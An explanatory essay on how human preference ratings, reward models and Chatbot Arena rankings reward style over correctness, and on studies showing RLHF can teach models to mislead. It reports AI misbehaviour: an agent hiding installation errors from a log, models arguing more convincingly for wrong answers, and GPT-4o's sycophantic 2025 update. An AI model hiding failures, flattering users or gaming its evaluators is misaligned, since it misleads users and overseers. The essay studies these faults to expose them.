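The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting lead is ln 3, or about 1.1.

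A leaderboard gives each AI model a single score. A reward model applies the same formula to individual answers, and its training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Both scores reflect how often people choose a model or answer, and correctness affects them only through those choices.

### Adding style to the formula

Suppose that raters respond to both correctness and style:

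P(A preferred) = σ(α × correctness difference + β × style difference)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, style is some measure of polish, and α and β are the weights raters give each. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.8, a wrong answer A beats an equally polished right answer B with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If A has a style advantage of 2, it wins with probability σ(−1 + 0.8 × 2) = σ(0.6), or about 65%. Any style advantage above 1.25 makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

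These raters care about correctness, but if an error is so well hidden that none of them notices it, correctness can't affect their choices. α is then 0, and the polished wrong answer wins 83% of the time. A low α can therefore mean either that raters don't mind errors or that they can't see them, and you can't tell which from their choices alone.

Collecting more ratings makes the result more precise without making it more accurate. The standard error of the share who choose the wrong answer is about 5 percentage points with 100 independent raters and about half a point with 10,000. But the share still settles at 65%, not at the 27% the wrong answer would get without its advantage in style.

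Majority voting, a common way to clean up ratings, makes this error worse. The wrong answer wins a majority 71% of the time with three such raters, 84% with 11, and more than 99% with 101. Extra raters help when their leanings differ, for example if some like long answers and others dislike them.

### What an overall rating leaves out

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much different errors lower an overall rating. One group of crowd workers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. Another group marked the same outputs for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, stating something false or misrepresenting the request. The researchers then estimated how many points each type of error took off the overall rating, using a Lasso regression, which sets the weakest effects to zero.

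Six of the ten types lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect. The other four types each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the study can't show whether raters would have ignored them if they had been more common.

By this measure, declining to answer lowers a system's rating more than answering falsely. But raters may have cared more about factual errors than the low weight suggests. The regression relied on crowd workers to mark the errors, and in the assertiveness experiment crowd workers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. They also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Unreliable marking reduces the estimated effect of errors. Either way, a developer who trains on the overall ratings gets data that penalises false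 statements lightly.

### Where reward models exaggerate people's tastes

A reward model may also respond to style more strongly than the people whose choices it learned from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy). One example of vagueness contrasted the claim that exercise supports health and enhances well-being with the more specific claim that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes.

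For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove it. GPT-4o had therefore rewritten both versions, which differed mainly in that feature. Three crowd workers judged each pair for four of the features. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, because those questions required specialist knowledge.

People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while four reward models averaged 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also chose vague answers about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. But they were similar to people in how often they chose structured answers (89.5% of the time) and, overall, sycophantic ones. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

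Some of these preferences could come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. Annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. People in the experiment, however, mostly rejected added jargon. The results probably differ because technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real knowledge of the subject, while the rewriter added the terms without the knowledge. A reward model trained on the ordinary answers can learn to favour the terms themselves.

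The proposed correction adds training pairs in which the rejected answer has the feature. To make them, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, without changing the labels. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points. Disagreement is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority of people chose different answers.

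| Feature | Change in how often models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The correction clearly brought the models closer to people on vagueness and jargon. It also weakened the models' preferences for structure and sycophancy, which had not exceeded people's, and disagreement on those two features may have risen slightly. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

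The length results show that matching people's average preference doesn't ensure agreement on individual pairs. The models' preference for long answers fell sharply, but they agreed with people about which answer was better barely more often than before. The raters also disagreed with each other. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority, compared with 57% for vagueness. A reward model can't reliably match such a divided majority, so part of its measured error on length is probably noise in the human votes. Agreement may be higher on vagueness partly because the researchers judged those pairs themselves and knew what they were testing.

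### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Rating errors also affect public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. Visitors compare answers from two models, and the site hides the models' names until they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking. In 2025, LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress* told visitors to choose the answer that "best fits your needs", a broader criterion than correctness.

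*Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced style control, which adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. It measures how two answers differ in length, counted in tokens (the word pieces that models process), and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It divides each difference by the two answers' total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then fits the models' scores and the style weights together. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary from prompt to prompt, so the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less.

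Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two otherwise equal models, an advantage of one unit on the normalised length scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. This effect is small in a single vote, but it can move a model several places when many models have similar scores. The table shows how ranks changed when LMSYS controlled for all four features.

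| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that long answers may also be better, for example because they show the reasoning behind a result. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues gives some support to this. It paired shorter and longer versions of answers to Chatbot Arena questions, and people usually rejected the longer version when the extra words added little. Voters on the site may therefore have favored some long answers for their content. If so, style control removes some of the credit a thorough model should get.

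The list of possible style features is also open-ended. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and emotional tone and gave the same warning about hidden causes. Arena's operators found that style had a different effect on their leaderboard for models that search the web than in ordinary chat, and in August 2025 they stopped controlling for style on that leaderboard by default while they studied the difference.

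### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, LMArena discovered that the version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was not the one the public could download. Meta had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for review, promised to add the public version from Hugging Face, and changed its policies.

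The experimental version of Maverick did well with voters. Example results in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which released the site's ranking code, put it 4 points below a preview of Grok 3 and 6 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash, with overlapping margins of error. People deciding whether to use Maverick could not get the version that was ranked, though its success with voters doesn't show that its answers were less accurate than the public version's.

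Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised the site more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that a small group of companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. They found that Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most. In their simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered several private versions on the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

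The highest of several scores tends to be too high because luck usually contributes to it. Suppose a developer enters ten identical models, and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. On the site's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, each score would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the ten would be about 17 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points therefore requires either far fewer votes or versions that really differ in how much voters like them. In the second case, voters really do prefer the best version, but its developer has had ten chances to find out what they like, while a rival without private testing has had one.

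The critics had a stake in the dispute. In a passage Willison quotes, they say they began the study after submitting their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticing that it appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models. They also say they believe their questions helped prompt the site to publish its testing policy in December 2024.

The operators defend private testing in the FAQ, arguing that AI companies privately try out many versions anyway and that codenamed testing lets the public influence which ones they release. Arena's policy dated April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows every developer to test multiple versions before release. According to the policy, reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. But reweighting doesn't replace missing votes, so a model that appears rarely still has a wider margin of error.

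Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has enough new votes from after its release. New votes can correct for early luck, but they don't remove the advantage of having tried many versions, because a version that truly appeals to voters will keep winning.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena's basic method is still to run anonymous battles and compute Bradley-Terry scores from them. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists style control as the default view of the text ranking in late October 2026. By Arena's count, the site's votes have grown from over 3 million in April 2025 to more than 82 million in 2026.

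The leading models' scores are very close. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking in early September with 1,507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes. The second-place model had 1,505, and the rest of the top ten had at least 1,492. A 15-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of battles. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions consistent with the margins of error. The margins of error account for chance in the votes, but not for a preference that most voters share.

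The operators have also found and corrected new biases. Since March 2026 they have turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May votes in those battles have counted. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula, much as it had for style. It also filters out repeated prompts, conversations in which the user asks a model to identify itself, and votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

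These methods can correct only for biases that somebody has identified and measured. Surge AI makes the harsher criticism that voters don't check facts and have no incentive to be thoughtful. That claim is too sweeping for millions of voters, and Surge AI has an interest in discrediting unpaid votes because it sells human data labelling. But the voting system doesn't require voters to check an answer, and a vote doesn't show whether they did.

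Arena also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that its paid evaluations for AI developers and other companies reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. Arena's policy allows it to share conversations from private tests with developers to help improve their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Arena has opened its ranking code and part of its data to outside checks. This makes errors in the calculation easier to find, but it can't show whether voters noticed errors in the answers.

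### When style is part of what users want

The simplest defence of preference ratings is that style matters to users. LMSYS said so when it introduced style control, and the operators describe human preferences as subjective but essential to building better AI. People and reward models also nearly agree about structured answers, which supports this view. Someone following a recipe may reasonably prefer numbered steps to a paragraph with the same content, and a ranking that ignored this preference would miss something useful.

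The defence is weaker when voters would change their minds on learning which answer was wrong. A cook who votes for a bread recipe because its numbered steps are easy to read also wants the bread to be edible. If the recipe calls for ten times too much salt, the vote records only the preference for readable steps. For a poem or a friendly chat, there may be no hidden fact that would change the vote, so it can be close to a full measure of quality. For a drug dose or a legal deadline, most people would choose the right answer over a wrong one, however polished the wrong one was.

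Citing a preference score as evidence of accuracy is a mistake. IT之家 notes that Arena's ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability. A company choosing a model to draft marketing copy may want to know which one users prefer, but a hospital choosing one to summarise patient records needs to know how often the summaries are wrong.

Style control doesn't close this gap, because removing the effect of polish doesn't help voters notice errors. In the formula, it sets the style difference to zero, which leaves σ(α × correctness difference). The right answer then beats the wrong one 73% of the time if voters notice errors and α is 1, but only 50% of the time if they can't see the errors and α is 0. Since November 2025, Arena has had a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Experts who write such prompts may be better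 at spotting errors, but answers to harder questions are also harder to check. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to estimate α directly from votes on questions with gold labels.

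## Whether training on human approval teaches models to look right

Training on people's preferences changes a model, whereas a leaderboard only records those preferences. A mistake that many raters share can therefore affect every answer the model gives after training.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues call correctness the true reward, a person's rating the human reward, and the score that RLHF optimizes the training reward.

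Sometimes a model finds outputs that score well but that nobody would like. In one older case, a model trained to write summaries got high scores from an automatic measure for barely readable text. A developer who reads a few such summaries will notice the problem. The problem is harder to notice when the reward model has picked up a weakness from the raters themselves, because answers that exploit the weakness both score well and please people. Approval then rises while correctness stays the same, and a developer who spot-checks the answers may be fooled too.

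Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a fault more common. In the idealised form of RLHF they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that depends on its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores, and ∝ means the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question with a convincing error 30% of the time and the truth 70% of the time, and the reward model scores the error one point higher. The error's share rises to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. If the truth scored one point higher instead, the error's share would fall to about 5% when β is 2.

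The same training can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others. Training has less effect on questions the model already answers reliably, because there are few errors to amplify. If the model had given the convincing error only 1% of the time before training, the share would rise to just 7% when β is 2.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

Even a careful evaluator can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything the AI does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, in which case the log shows any error, or add a command that hides error messages.

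The table uses one set of values from the paper's appendix. Hiding an error loses one extra point, because the user would rather know about it.

| Outcome | True value | Value the evaluator infers from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA both work | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |

In the last row, the log shows only that the drivers work. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, which would be worth 1, or that it hid a failure, which would be worth −5, so the average is −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the normal method is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth only 3, but the evaluator values it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it. The normal method would look better only if the evaluator thought a hidden failure was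 more than five times as likely as an early stop.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and also makes the evaluator overestimate the results by more on average. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

Overjustification is the opposite fault, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Formally, the policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimate but achieves less than the best policy.

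They prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly best to one that is. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons from evaluators who choose according to what they believe happened.

Making evaluators more suspicious can replace one fault with the other. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a true value of 1. Stopping produces a short log, and an evaluator who is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure would value it at −4.4. Trying the installation with full logging has a true value of −2.5, which the evaluator judges correctly. Because that is higher than −4.4, RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

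The evaluators in this theorem are mathematical models, and it doesn't establish how often real systems behave this way. The gap also disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, because the evaluator would then allow for the hidden errors. Real evaluators may gradually learn some of the ways a model's outputs mislead them, but they would have to do so before their ratings were used in training.

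### The experiment with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested the idea with human evaluators on two kinds of task. For QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. For APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote solutions in Python. The models had 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024.

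The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other on general preference data from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how evaluators worked in a pilot study. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

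Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task after a trial that excluded ten others. Each had three minutes per question, could consult the passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were reading.

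Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The table gives the change in approval in percentage points and the other figures as percentages before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
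| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the first setup, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They had also become worse at recognising right answers. If correctness stayed the same, the figures imply that out of every 100 answers, they approved about 11 more wrong ones and about 5 fewer right ones. In programming, nearly all the extra mistakes were approvals of wrong programs.

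The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained as they had before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

Before training, the model argued for one answer to a reading question and then switched to the other, which the evaluator noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test the evaluator tried. The program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every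 test the evaluator wrote.

As a check, the researchers also trained models on the true reward, meaning the right answer or the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less. This supports the view that the problem was the original training reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Whether the setup was realistic

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the pipeline Wen and colleagues had presented as standard practice was not standard in the reading task.

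During training, both reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The model in training received a passage, but the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified between 86% and 88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Under these conditions, the model could learn to argue well for a guess but not to answer correctly.

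The critics then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

The critics also ran a version that kept the newer model and the other changes but again left out the text missing from the original runs. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the passage mattered. But they did not see the pattern from their rerun of the original code, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. Missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern. The older model or the way it was prompted must have contributed, and the critics did not have the computing budget to find out which.

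The original researchers replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that human judges in earlier experiments had not seen the full text of the story. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts. The critics answered that those earlier judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the published paper mentions neither limit.

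The reply is partly right. Raters often lack the information to check an answer, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will share that limitation. But the people in this experiment had the passage in front of them for three minutes, while the reward models never had it. The setup was therefore harsher than the human situation it was meant to imitate, and it also kept the model in training from working out the right answer. The reading results show what can happen when neither the reward model nor the model in training can check what is true, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

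The finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the training still holds. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and nothing they found suggests that the evaluators' verdicts were recorded wrongly. In the rerun, nobody showed human evaluators the 28% of answers that were still wrong, so it is unknown whether those answers had become more convincing.

The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most problem descriptions were complete, and the main cause of the effect was that the reward checked only two easy tests, which the paper reported. The critics did not rerun this task with corrected code.

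Chandna and colleagues call it clearly true that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products. But they question how strongly the incentive operates when paid annotators, rather than users, supply the ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. In an online marketplace scenario, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

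### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

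On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said it trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

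OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It chose to release the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

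The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that flatters them will also do well in a trial that counts thumbs-up. The expert testers' judgement was useful because they were assessing quality instead, and some of them noticed what the users' ratings had missed. Experts don't always catch such mistakes, however.

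This is the clearest case from a widely used product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its account as an early assessment, and didn't publish results with only the thumbs-up signal removed. It also reported no measurements of whether the model's factual answers had become less accurate, so the case is mainly about agreement and flattery. The fault was also obvious enough for the company to act within days, unlike a subtle error in a proof.

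### How often agreement scores higher

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the conditions for such a failure are. They added a false belief to factual questions, with wording such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

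On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave a higher average score to replies that agreed with the false belief than to replies that corrected it. On the rest, corrections scored higher on average. A model then produced several replies to each question, and only the highest-scoring one was kept. As the number of replies grew, agreement with the false belief became more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second, as the formula predicts.

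Human feedback had thus taught these reward models to prefer the truth on most questions, an important result in its favour. They still failed to do so on a large minority of questions, and these failures mattered more after training. A version of the model trained with RLHF agreed with false beliefs more often across the whole set than the version before it.

A rater might favour a reply that agrees with a mistaken belief because agreement seems kind, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone who asks a question based on a misconception will probably still hold it when they read the answer. Thumbs-up data comes from people rating replies to their own prompts, while paid annotators usually rate replies to prompts that someone else wrote. Nobody has tested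 the conjecture directly, but if it is right, it would explain why user feedback caused trouble for OpenAI and why the critics of Wen and colleagues treat the two kinds of feedback separately.

The same mathematics suggests a correction, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from making such replies more common. In the example where the convincing error scores one point higher, it would be one point. The developer must reliably detect both the false belief and the reply's agreement with it, which can be as subtle as leaving a false premise unchallenged. The researchers proved that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

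### What comes along with a friendly manner

Training on human approval might also reduce accuracy even when no rater ever prefers a false statement. If raters reward friendliness, and making a model friendlier also causes it to make more errors, training on their ratings would increase both.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the second half of this chain. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had a language model make each one warmer without changing its content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies. The training used no human ratings, so the study isn't a test of RLHF.

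On four sets of questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Medical questions had the largest increase of the four sets, at 8.6 points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject this as a myth, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

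To check whether training on any new style would damage the models, the researchers also trained three of them on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest one dropped in general knowledge. So they still had most of the relevant knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have missed the problem.

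The warm replies included validating language as well as sympathy, so the models may have learned to validate what users said, whether or not it was true. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, might avoid the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. The models date from 2024, and a company with a more elaborate training process may already avoid it. But the experiment shows that developers can't assume a change of tone won't affect accuracy. Instructing the models to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

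### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned reward with an automatic check, such as unit tests or a proof checker. Sounding confident or agreeing with the user doesn't increase the reward from such a check. Shapira and colleagues note that if a model is still rewarded for bad work, the fault lies in the check's specification rather than in people's preferences.

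Automatic checks are hard to specify well. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues used one from the start, but it failed because its two easy tests covered too little of what the program had to do. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing every test instead, correctness rose and evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. Automatic checking doesn't remove the gap between the training reward and the true reward, but developers can narrow the gap by adding tests.

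Training with an automatic check also improves only what the check covers. In the reading task, rewarding correct answers improved the model's choices but not its explanations, which didn't affect the reward. Evaluators found the explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure, even though the model was right more often than before. Evaluators could underrate a model trained this way, because it wasn't trained to show people why its answer is correct.

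Giving the reward model more evidence is a middle option between a full automatic check and a rater's impression. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues still used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which have known biases, but the model now had the passage, and accuracy rose by 23 points. Preference data may be good enough for training when the evidence is available during scoring.

Many requests have no such evidence. No test can immediately confirm that leaving a job was good advice or that a research proposal is worth a year's work. Developers can replace human evaluators with AI judges that follow written rules, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for that approach. But AI judges have their own biases. In the 2025 comparison of reward models and raters, three commercial models chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did.

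Most work by AI agents combines both kinds of task. In the installation example, a script that tries to run CUDA would detect the failure whatever the log showed, so hiding the error would gain the agent nothing. But the user may also want to know why the installation failed and whether it is worth trying again. The script can't grade that explanation, so the agent's reward for it still depends on whether a reader finds it convincing.

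## Claims about AI abilities that were too high, and too low

Companies and researchers often cite people's judgements of an AI system's work to support public claims about its abilities. If the judges miss errors, the claims will be too high. Claims can also be too high even when the judgements are sound, if somebody picks the best examples or treats good results on one test as proof of general competence. Other claims have been too low because people explained away what systems could do or expected progress to be slower than it was.

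### Human parity in machine translation

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as the point at which people's scores for a system's translations do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same text. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence and one translation at a time, and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5.

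The study was careful in many ways. The researchers planted damaged translations to catch inattentive workers, repeated the evaluation on different samples, and released their data. They warned that parity didn't mean the translations were free of errors, and that it might not extend to other languages or subjects. The workers could also tell good translations from bad ones, since they gave Microsoft's public translation service only 56.0 and Google's only 54.1.

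But if parity means finding no significant difference, it is easier to reach when raters notice less. Raters who can see the gap between a mediocre system and a good one may still miss a smaller gap between the good one and a professional.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, ran a more sensitive test on the same translations. They asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions of single sentences and of whole articles. One group saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. Another saw only the English and judged which read better. The table gives the share of choices that favoured the human version, excluding ties.

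| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | 46% | 58% |
| Which is better English? | 62% | 69% |

Only the 46% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so even professionals couldn't tell the two versions apart on meaning when they saw one sentence at a time. They needed the whole article to see a difference. In one article, the human translator called a new app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees the sentences separately can't notice that the names don't match. The test was small, with four translators for each question, and they agreed with each other only slightly to moderately.

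The choice of test sentences also favored Microsoft's system. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, point out that half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English and had been translated into Chinese before the system translated them back. Translators tend to simplify, so translated text is easier to translate again. The sentences originally written in Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied by one standard measure. On those, Toral and colleagues found the human translation significantly better than the system's, while the system was slightly ahead on the sentences originally written in English.

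The crowd workers' original scores, when limited to sentences first written in Chinese, also put the human translation significantly ahead. So the crowd workers had noticed some of the difference, but the mixed test set had hidden it.

The raters' expertise also mattered. Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers rank the same translations. On their ranking scale, the human version led the machine's by 1.05 points among the professionals and by 0.38 among the researchers. The professionals also agreed with each other about twice as well as the researchers did. Two years later, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reviewed the same dispute and listed the choice of raters, the missing context and the quality of the human translations as the weak points.

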